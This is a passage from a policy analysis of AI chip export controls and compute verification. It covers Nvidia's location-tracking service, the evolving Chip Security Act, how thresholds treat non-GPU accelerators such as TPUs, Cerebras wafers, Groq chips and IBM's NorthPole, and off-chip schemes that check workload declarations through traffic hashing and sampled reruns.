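That leaves out many buyers, including server dealers and companies that run chips for their own use. The suspects in the two prosecutions allegedly used freight forwarders and false end-user papers, and a front company would be unlikely to volunteer for monitoring. Neoclouds still matter, however. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating one of them, Megaspeed in Singapore, for more than a year over suspected diversion, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed deployed. Signed location records could give an outsider a way to test such a statement.

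The evidence is stronger for newer chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but provides attestation only for the last two. For the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, BIS would be relying on software that the customer controls, although the prototype suggests that Nvidia could provide stronger evidence. The list of supported generations also omits that of the A100, a chip that appears in the Earthmade indictment.

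Nvidia has not announced a deadline for the neoclouds or explained how it will verify location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not described any penalty for refusing either. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, so a BIS official might see the records only by asking the customer for them.

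Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips gives a rough idea of scale:

100,000 ÷ 20,200,000 ≈ 0.5%

The two figures are hard to compare because Epoch AI's is an earlier estimate that covers several makers, while Nvidia counts only its own GPUs and doesn't say how many are abroad. A better comparison would use the number of Nvidia GPUs held by foreign neoclouds, which Nvidia has not published. Single export deals are also large relative to the total. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* reports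 a further Saudi agreement for 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs. That deal alone would involve at least four times as many GPUs as Fleet Intelligence now covers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement rather than a seller's policy, but Congress has loosened the bill considerably since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The table compares his version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the text Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

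| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required check | Location verification in every covered chip | Any of several methods, including site audits |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report | The final rule "may include" a duty to report |
| Chips not made or marketed for data centres | No separate exemption | Exempt |
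| Stronger checks later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The June text covers chips and computers under the export-control entries 3A090 and 4A090, some related entries, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It accepts four kinds of check:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements by a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps secure control of them;
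- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The Secretary may require different methods for different regions and companies, and may keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

Descriptions of the bill often miss these changes. Avellar, writing in September 2026, quotes the stricter 2025 wording, which required location verification for every chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which still required Commerce to include a reporting duty in its final rule. By June that duty had become optional. Without it, a company that found thousands of its chips had stopped responding would have no obligation under the Act to tell anyone.

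Rehman, who says she has no legal background, makes two other criticisms that are accurate for the June text. "Periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. The timetable is also slow. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and put them in force by the end of the year. It would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger checks, and two more years to require them. Commerce could act before any of these deadlines.

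The bill has met little open resistance in Congress. The House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported plans to include it in the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final version. Eastland reports that the attached bills had changed very little in the final negotiations. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, though its final wording was not yet public in early December.

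### What other makers would owe

Like Nvidia, AMD sells accelerators that customers install in their own buildings. Under the June text, its exported data-centre chips would need one of the four checks. Google and Amazon also design accelerators but run many of them in their own data centres, so they could use the second method. If Commerce was satisfied that Google controlled the operation, repair and disposal of its chips in a foreign data centre, Google could periodically state that it still had all of them, and no chip would have to respond to a signal. If Google placed its chips in a customer's building and gave up that control, it would need audits or timed replies.

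A start-up could meet the duty by arranging audits, even if its chip had no key. This makes the bill easy to extend to new hardware, because it can cover a new accelerator from the day the chip first ships. But audits don't improve as the chip does. An auditor has to travel to each site to count a start-up's boards, and the cost is hardest on a company with a few hundred chips in many places, whereas Nvidia can spread the cost of software and servers over millions of chips.

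For timed replies to work on other makers' chips, each chip needs its own key, firmware that protects the key, and an entry in a register that the verifier trusts. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have these, but the H100 prototype doesn't show that an AMD accelerator could run the same check. Google and Amazon put security chips of their own design, Titan and Nitro, in their servers, but a key on the server's circuit board identifies only the board, which could still reply after someone removed the accelerators. Published evidence doesn't establish which AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators have their own protected key, so BIS would have to determine that chip by chip.

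The June text does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Verification of an accelerator without a suitable key would therefore probably rely on audits or company statements until the maker redesigned the chip. The required assessment could still recommend incentives for adding such features, including looser export rules for chips that have them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a more ambitious design, a secure processor attached to the accelerator to enforce rules on its use. It estimates that adding a location check to such a device would take less than a year, though the device might make location unimportant because a government could control the chip remotely.

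The makers would also have to share landmark servers, which Nvidia now runs alone. If each company operated its own, BIS would receive evidence about every chip from the firm that profited from selling it. A common set of servers could time replies from any maker's chips and would spare start-ups the expense of building a network. The June text requires a "trusted" landmark server but doesn't specify who should run it.

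The text also doesn't settle who must comply. It tells Commerce to consult on which categories of people the requirement covers. It exempts manufacturers that don't design the chips they make, which excludes TSMC. Because TSMC is the manufacturer the designers share, it could have given an inspector a single list of finished chips to compare with exporters' accounts. That comparison remains possible if Commerce chooses to keep a record of chips, because it may ask manufacturers for information for that record.

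Some of the text's wording could also cause disputes about unusual accelerators. It excludes microprocessors "such as central processing units" that are not GPUs "or similar products", so a maker might argue that its chip is excluded because it is a processor unlike a GPU. The phrase about functionally equivalent items supports covering such a chip, and the final rule would need to resolve the conflict before these chips sold in large numbers.

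### Nvidia's change of position

In August 2025 Nvidia rejected the idea of building remote controls into its chips, saying they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). It also denied installing secret tracking devices. Earlier that year its CEO, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of any chip diversion, though Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes traders openly selling H100s in a Shenzhen market.

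Nvidia then built an optional tracking service for customers, while its trade association told Congress that mandatory tracking might be infeasible. In late 2025 the company also led a successful lobbying campaign against another chip bill, which would have given American buyers priority. Nvidia went further in its November 2026 announcement, making tracking compulsory for some customers and saying it was confident that Congress and the administration could set appropriate limits on which chips to export and how many. The Standard calls this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

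It came as three congressional committees were about to question Huang and lawmakers were deciding whether to put the chip bills in the defence package. Nvidia also had less to protect in China, where its revenue from data-centre chips was close to zero by August. The business at risk was now in South-East Asia, where Nvidia had stopped shipments to four countries after the new BIS rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Tracking might help Nvidia get those sales back. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about a new layer of compliance but would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped win approval for GPUs.

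Nvidia's new policy therefore does support a location check, but one that Nvidia designed, that applies to customers it selected, and that sends data through its own service. Nvidia still objects to kill switches. Other makers may find it hard to do the same. Neoclouds accept Nvidia's terms because they need its chips, but a start-up looking for its first foreign customers can't easily demand that they install monitoring software.

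### Security, cost and foreign customers

Nvidia's main argument in 2025 was that hackers as well as governments would eventually use a hidden way into a chip. This is persuasive against a kill switch, since anyone who stole control of one could shut down data centres around the world. It is weaker against a location check that times the chip's reply, because the chip only has to sign a number. TRT World reports that security specialists believe makers can add location verification without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data.

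Supporters overstate the legal protection, however. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group campaigning for the bill, claims that the legislation explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring a kill switch. It lacks the outright ban that a worried customer would want, and the June text leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers untouched.

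Privacy is a stronger objection to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence than to location checks in general. A landmark needs only a signed reply from the chip and the time the reply took to arrive. Fleet Intelligence also sends data on how hard each GPU is working, from which someone might infer when a customer is training a model. A regulator could avoid most of this privacy problem by requiring only the signed reply and making the other data optional. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and a narrower check would at least be easier for other governments to examine.

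Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods for showing where a chip goes and finds growing interest in them, partly because of counterfeiting. The working prototype also makes the trade association's doubts about feasibility hard to defend for Nvidia's recent GPUs. But neither side has good figures on cost, and the prototype doesn't show what it would cost to find out why some chips don't report or to audit sites. The June text orders a cost analysis only after enactment, so Congress would vote before seeing it. The possible benefit is uncertain too. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts smuggling at tens of thousands of chips a year, while CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Smugglers have reason to hide the true number, which better location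 data would help establish.

The argument about foreign customers relies on a comparison with satellite exports. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He fears that chip buyers will also avoid American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

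Huawei grew inside China, where American controls already limited what Nvidia could sell, and before any tracking requirement existed, so its growth doesn't show that tracking drives buyers away. A location check, unlike a refused licence, also leaves an approved buyer free to purchase the chip. But the satellite case does show that customers may switch suppliers to escape American conditions, and they could do so more easily as foreign accelerators improve. The June text allows for this. It requires Commerce to compare foreign chips with American ones every year, and lets it waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if Commerce's existing powers can't deal with a large supply of uncovered foreign chips. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the waiver.

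## Accelerators that are not GPUs

Regulators wrote most of today's chip rules with Nvidia's GPUs in mind, but other kinds of chips provide a large share of the world's AI computing power. Some train the largest models, some can only run models trained on other hardware, and some exist only in laboratories. A verification regime can easily cover such a chip if the US measures, TPP and performance density, reflect what it can do, and if inspectors who count high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging would notice its production. Several of these designs do not meet both conditions.

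### Cloud companies' own chips

Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon designs Trainium. Both chips do most of their arithmetic in large grids of simple units, called systolic arrays. The chip loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid and streams data across it. Each unit multiplies the number that arrives by the one it holds, adds the result to a running total and passes the total to its neighbour. A GPU also has units for multiplying grids of numbers, but the TPU and Trainium lack most of the general-purpose circuits that surround those units and let a GPU draw graphics or simulate weather.

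Both chips can train the largest models, and both are used on a large scale. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. In October 2025 Amazon said that Project Rainier, a cluster it built for the AI developer Anthropic, held nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed the same month to using up to one million TPUs, and that Meta began talks about TPUs in February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs. Epoch AI also reports that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then.

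TPP measures these chips sensibly, because they do the same multiplications on short numbers as a GPU. Google gives its Ironwood TPU a speed of 4,614 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

4,614 × 8 ≈ 36,900

That is slightly more than the TPP of Nvidia's B200. Ironwood and Trainium also use HBM and advanced packaging, so an inspector who counted those parts would find these chips.

Accelerators that are not GPUs are harder to count once they leave the factory. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which reports its revenue and has disclosed shipments. It is least confident in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium, where large data centres establish a minimum but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence. Amazon keeps most of these chips in its own buildings, so outsiders have no sale to trace. A verification regime would need to compare the packaging company's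 output figures with Amazon's own inventory.

### Processors the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras, an American company, instead uses most of the wafer as a single processor. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the H100. It has 900,000 small cores with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them, so data can move between cores without leaving the silicon.

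A model too large for the wafer can still be trained on it, because the system keeps the parameters in a separate memory unit and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. Cerebras and its partners have trained models with tens of billions of parameters this way, though the company now mainly sells fast inference. The design already matters commercially. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity in stages through 2028.

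Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for its wafer, which would give a TPP of 2,000,000. That speed may assume sparse data, which BIS does not count. But even if the dense speed were a tenth as high, the TPP would be 200,000, more than 40 times the limit of 4,800, so the definition would still cover the wafer.

Counting units is less reliable, because one wafer equals about 13 or 126 H100s by TPP, depending on which of those two figures is used. A register that recorded each processor as one chip would badly understate what a Cerebras customer had. The wafer also has no HBM and does not need CoWoS packaging, so an inspector at a memory factory would see no sign of it. TSMC makes the wafers and could report every one it ships to Cerebras, but the regime would have to request those reports separately. Outside estimates would not supply the same information,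 because Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Huawei, Nvidia and Google as the makers it tracks, but not Cerebras.

### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

When a GPU generates text, it spends much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from HBM. A chip can avoid the wait by storing the parameters beside the arithmetic circuits, in a fast type of memory called SRAM. But SRAM takes up so much silicon that an ordinary-sized chip holds only a few hundred megabytes. A model therefore has to be spread over dozens or hundreds of chips, each of which does part of the calculation and passes a small intermediate result to the next.

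Groq, an American company, built its chips this way, and Nvidia now sells the third generation. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, Nvidia announced the production release in August 2026, with up to 256 chips in a rack. The chips run models but do not train them. Nvidia's GPUs process the user's prompt, and the Groq chips generate the answer. In a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the system generated 3,400 tokens (pieces of words) per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. This was about four times as fast as the nearest competitor, but Nvidia supplied a private, pre-release system, while the competitors' figures came from services open to the public. The cloud company Nebius is the first to deploy the product, so there can't yet be many racks in use.

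A chip without HBM can still have a high TPP. Groq's first chip was advertised at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 6,000, so the US definition would cover it. But the limited route for sales to China that BIS opened in January 2026 has a ceiling on memory speed that misses chips like this one. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the ceiling counts only traffic between the chip and its DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. Groq's first chip reads its SRAM at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, 12 times the ceiling, but none of this would count.

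### Checking the claims about NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole is a clearer test of the operation count, because its count is low and it still runs small models very fast. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) uses it as the main evidence that rules based on operation counts will miss neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain. The paper cites a system of 16 NorthPole cards, each with 192 megabytes of memory and 13 terabytes per second of bandwidth, running a model with 3 billion parameters.

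These figures match the original experiment, which *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The researchers cut the design of an 8-billion-parameter IBM model from 36 layers to 14 so that it would fit on 16 cards. Each layer went on its own card, and the output layer took the last two. The parameters, at 4 bits each, filled about 1.5 of the system's 3.1 gigabytes, and much of the rest held the model's record of each conversation. Together, the cards generated 28,356 tokens per second while using 672 watts, and each user waited just under a millisecond per token.

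A later IBM system makes it possible to calculate the chip's TPP. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) reports 115,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for a rack of 288 cards. The die measures 800 square millimetres.

115,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 400 trillion operations per second per card
400 × 4 = a TPP of about 1,600
1,600 ÷ 800 = a performance density of about 2

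The US definition covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, but only if their density is at least 3.2, so it excludes NorthPole. NorthPole would also score zero on adjusted peak performance, the 2006 measure for whole computers.

So Kashif and her co-authors are right that a current threshold misses NorthPole, but their explanation is wrong. They say that neuromorphic chips work through spikes, brief signals that trigger a calculation only when something happens, and that such work has no clear equivalent in ordinary operations. NorthPole does ordinary operations instead. Appuswamy and colleagues explain that each of its 256 cores contains a multiplier that does 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. The Next Platform, a trade publication, concluded that the chip does plain vector and matrix arithmetic without imitating synapses.

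A conventional model with 3 billion parameters needs roughly 6 billion operations per token on either NorthPole or an H100, since each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. This conflicts with another suggestion by Kashif and colleagues, that NorthPole needs about a hundredth as many operations as an H100 for similar accuracy. Their concern about chips that keep learning from new data does not apply to NorthPole, because IBM trained the model beforehand and its parameters stay fixed while it runs.

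They also treat limits on chips and limits on training as the same problem. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training a model. IBM trained its 3-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

3 × 10⁹ × 10¹² × 6 ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

The model is far below the EU threshold because it is small, and running it on an H100 would not change that. TPP does not measure NorthPole's memory speed, and the same omission let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. A single NorthPole card reads its memory almost four times as fast as an H100 does.

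### Energy and delay per token

Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators look at how much energy a chip uses and how long it takes to produce an output on a standard task, instead of operation counts. They cite a result in which NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100. IBM reported that figure for an H100 serving one request at a time, which is the least efficient way to use one. The table shows the effect of having GPUs handle more requests together. Its energy figures are each card's power divided by the number of tokens it produces per second. The L4 is a small Nvidia data-centre GPU.

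| Chip | Requests handled together | Tokens per second per card | Delay per token (milliseconds) | Energy per token (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 28 | 1,772 | 1.0 | 0.024 |
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| L4 | 64 | 1,381 | 46.3 | 0.052 |

With 16 requests, NorthPole's energy advantage over the H100 falls from 72.7 times to about 9 times, and the H100 produces nearly twice as many tokens per card. NorthPole's advantage over the L4 is only 2.2 times, although the L4's users wait far longer. NorthPole is still better on both energy and delay in every row, even though it is made with a much older process.

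Other choices also affected the comparison. IBM measured NorthPole's power but used one fixed figure for each GPU, which it acknowledges may make the GPUs look less efficient than they are. The GPUs used 16-bit intermediate values while NorthPole used 4-bit ones, because IBM knew of no software that would let the GPUs use 4-bit values. The power figures also exclude the servers. NorthPole cards used 42 watts each in the experiment, but DeBole and colleagues report 30 kilowatts for their full rack, or about 104 watts per card. GPUs need servers too, so a fair test would include them for both.

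A bigger difficulty for a regulator is that the test in which NorthPole did better used a very small model. Because everything has to fit in on-chip memory, the number of cards rises quickly with the size of the model. DeBole and colleagues need 84 cards for a model with 8 billion parameters and 440 for one with 120 billion. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 2,600 cards, or nine racks, just to store it at 4 bits per parameter. NorthPole also can't train models, and a regulator couldn't tell that from energy or delay per token. A regulator who relied on those two figures would rank it above the H100, which can both train and run models.

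Energy per token would be more useful for estimating hidden capacity. Suppose an inspector estimates a building's output from its electricity use, assuming that it contains H100s. If the chips inside did the same work with a ninth of the electricity, the inspector would underestimate the output ninefold. Measuring the energy per token of each new design would help correct that.

### Spiking, analogue and light-based designs

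In neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2, artificial neurons send spikes to one another, and a neuron does work only when a spike arrives. Some of these chips can also change the strength of their own connections as they run. A peak rate of operations is a poor measure of such a chip's performance, because most of its neurons are inactive most of the time. According to Kashif and colleagues, makers before 2023 reported results in units as different as spikes per neuron and joules per task. A group of universities and companies then proposed NeuroBench, a common set of tests for accuracy, delay and energy.

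Published results don't yet suggest that neuromorphic chips can compete with GPUs for large models. Kashif and colleagues report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise one handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. The GPU uses at least 4,000 times as much energy, but digit recognition is a simple task that leaves most of a GPU idle. Intel's largest neuromorphic system in 2024, Hala Point, contained 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Factories make neuromorphic chips only in small runs, and their most likely uses are in medical devices and vehicles, where low power matters more than scale.

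Analogue chips use physical quantities instead of binary digits. Each memory cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage, the current through the cell is the product of the two, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. Photonic chips do something similar with light, for instance by dimming a beam in proportion to a parameter. In both cases noise limits the accuracy, and converting the results back into digital form takes energy. Researchers and start-ups have built working devices, but neither approach has a known role in training or running the leading models. (The optical links in Nvidia's Groq racks only carry data between chips, which do their arithmetic electronically.)

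TPP is awkward for these devices because an analogue multiplication has no bit length. Someone has to decide how many bits its accuracy is worth. A chip that did 400 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second would score:

2 × 400 × 4 = 3,200 if its accuracy counts as 4 bits
2 × 400 × 8 = 6,400 if it counts as 8 bits

The two scores fall on either side of the 4,800 limit, so the maker would have a reason to choose the lower one. Performance density could be undefined, because a photonic die may have no advanced transistors, and the formula would then divide by zero. These chips can also work without HBM, and many don't need an advanced factory. If one of them became useful for large models, tracking based on today's supply chain could miss it.

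### Which designs matter now

A verification regime that left out TPUs and Trainium would miss a large share of the world's AI computing power. Cerebras wafers and Groq chips belong in it too, although there are far fewer of them. The regime can still treat spiking, analogue and photonic processors as laboratory devices, even though some are on sale for small tasks.

NorthPole is a borderline case. IBM has a working rack connected to its cloud software but still describes it as a research prototype. Technology readiness levels, a common scale for engineering projects, don't resolve the question. Ansari adapts that scale to rate proposed checks on chips, and his top category includes both working prototypes and products, so NorthPole would rank with the TPU, which exists in vastly greater numbers.

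The quantity of chips is therefore better evidence than their readiness. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies above 12,000,000 TPP, and reaching that figure would take about 7,500 NorthPole cards, or 26 racks. A factory order of that size would justify adding the chip to a list, as would a cloud company offering a large model on it to paying customers. For a spiking or analogue chip, an independent test on a language model with billions of parameters would be a sensible first sign. Evidence of training, such as a published account of a large model trained from start to finish on the new hardware, should carry more weight than any of these.

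Regulators would have to look for this evidence themselves, because the factory controls might not produce it. NorthPole uses no HBM, and GlobalFoundries makes it with a 12-nanometre process that doesn't need the most advanced lithography machines. It has 22 billion transistors, and BIS originally let packagers rebut its presumption that a chip is controlled if the chip had fewer than 30 billion.

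### Three ways to write the definition

Export lists already define some computers by architecture. Entry 4A004 on the list shared by members of the Wassenaar Arrangement covers systolic array, neural and optical computers, and the United States has the same entry, as a rule reproduced by Justia (2023) shows. The entry's definitions fit current accelerators badly, although its title seems to cover them. A systolic array computer must let the user control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates, which a TPU does not. A neural computer must be able to change its own connections in response to earlier data, which a spiking chip that learns can do but NorthPole cannot. An optical computer needs logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices, so a photonic chip that returns to electronics after each step could fall outside the definition. The entry also has no minimum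 speed, so a slow laboratory device could need a licence under it while a TPU did not.

An operation count avoids arguments over how to classify a chip, and it ranks TPUs, Trainium chips and Cerebras wafers roughly correctly. Its main weakness is that it ignores memory speed. BIS could add memory speed to the formula, but it would have to include SRAM to catch a chip like NorthPole. To avoid also catching ordinary processors, which have small, very fast SRAM caches, the formula would need to account for memory capacity as well as speed.

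A definition based on measured performance would cover any design, including one with no meaningful operation count. The regulator would choose a model and fix its accuracy, the prompt length, the number of simultaneous users and the equipment included in the power measurement. A laboratory would then record tokens per second, delay and energy. Training would need a separate test. These choices can greatly change the results. In IBM's comparison, the number of requests alone changed the H100's energy per token eightfold. Results also depend on software, so a maker could submit a chip with poor software to get a low score and release better software after the export.

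Operation counts are therefore still the best first filter, supplemented by a measured test for unusual chips that score below the threshold but are about to sell in large numbers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security features for AI chips, expect that an international body would have to decide which chips are relevant to AI. They consider technical thresholds imperfect but workable if governments monitor and renegotiate them, and they think a regime could govern the most powerful models even if small amounts of computing power escaped it. NorthPole chips currently provide only a small amount, so a regulator with few staff would do better to get reliable counts of Trainium chips first.

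## Verification equipment outside the chip

A regulator can work out how much computing power a company has by counting its Trainium chips or Cerebras wafers, but the count doesn't show what the company does with that power. Chipmakers could build in features that record this, but every maker would have to add them to every design, and some will refuse. Off-chip verification instead uses equipment placed around the chips, such as power meters and recorders on network cables. Inspectors could use this equipment without the chipmaker's help, as long as the data centre's operator lets them in.

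*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of chips for months. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, either taps that copy data passing between machines or sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and they work for any kind of chip. Large projects have many potential witnesses; Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. But equipment still matters because a state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people.

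### One check from declaration to comparison

Suppose a company tells inspectors that its data centre only answers customers' questions with an approved model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would record evidence for testing such a claim. Together with the reruns that Baker and colleagues describe, a full check has five steps:

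1. The operator declares each workload, including the model, the code, the data and the chips it used.
2. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal what the data say. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the data.
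3. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The operator must produce the data behind each one, and an altered record would no longer match its hash.
4. A separate computing facility, guarded by both sides, reruns the declared work on those records. The inspectors supply and secure the machines, while the operator controls what information leaves.
5. The facility compares the new results with the recorded ones. A mismatch leads to an inquiry.

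To check training, inspectors pick two consecutive checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. They rerun the training between the two and see whether the result matches the later copy.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. A splitter on the optical fibre that carries the hashes gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking. The gateway overwrites spare fields in the network traffic and sends data out on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing.

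The gateway covers only the exits it is attached to. An operator could still run undeclared work and keep the results inside, or send them out by another route, so someone also has to monitor the building. A successful rerun doesn't prove that the declared work was done, because the operator might have constructed a record that reruns correctly. Baker and colleagues would make this harder by requiring random starting parameters and a random order of training data, both of which inspectors could verify. Researchers have done only a few experiments on such defences.

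The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. However, other engineers have already filtered traffic in a similar way at that higher speed.

### How many records to rerun

Rerunning everything would take as much computing power as the original work, so inspectors would take a random sample. If they rerun a share *s* of the records and *m* records are false, the chance that the sample contains at least one false record is:

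1 − (1 − s)^m

| False records | 0.1% rerun | 1% rerun | 10% rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A small sample will therefore probably catch a violation that takes thousands of false records, but miss one that takes ten.

If the operator falsifies a fixed share of its records, the result depends on the number of checks and not on the size of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would very probably catch an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records:

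1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 96%

But in a data centre with 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is as much as 200 chips can do. If the operator misreports only 0.01%, the same 3,200 checks have a 27% chance of catching it. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they rerun. If they recognise only half, the 96% chance falls to 80%.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Inspectors may fail to recognise a false record because honest reruns can also differ slightly from the original. Computers round fractional numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate:

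(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A GPU does many additions at once and may combine the results in a different order each time, because that is faster. Different kinds of chip may also divide up the additions differently or keep intermediate results at a different precision. A tiny difference in the result can make a language model output a different word, which then changes the rest of its answer.

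Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, and an operator could hide information within the tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues put the room for hidden information at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could send out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the data centre runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer.

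Baker and colleagues list six reasons why rerunning a trained model may give different results, and propose a remedy for each. The operator records the random seeds the model used to choose its words, and inspectors reuse them. Inspectors rerun whole batches of requests, because in some models one customer's request affects how the model handles another's. Both sides follow the same rules for rounding and for numbers too large to store, and they repeat calculations that a rare hardware fault may have spoiled. The operator runs the model on whole numbers so that the order of addition doesn't change the total.

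Whole numbers would be especially useful for new hardware, because two very different chips could then produce identical results. But the operator would have to serve its customers a whole-number version of the model, which may not run any faster. The alternative is to keep the chip type, software and batch size the same, which Cankaya and colleagues report is already enough for reruns to match exactly. They add that DeepSeek published software in 2026 that gives repeatable results, reportedly with little loss of speed. Training can also be repeated exactly, and Google trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure, but GPUs run faster when they don't have to add numbers in a fixed order.

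Inspectors checking work done on a new accelerator must choose a machine for the rerun. They could obtain a small number of the same chips, but a flaw hidden by the maker could falsify both the original run and the rerun. The operator could instead convert its code to run on chips that the inspectors trust. Inspectors could also imitate the new chip in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would work only for tiny samples.

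### Taps between chips and limits on traffic

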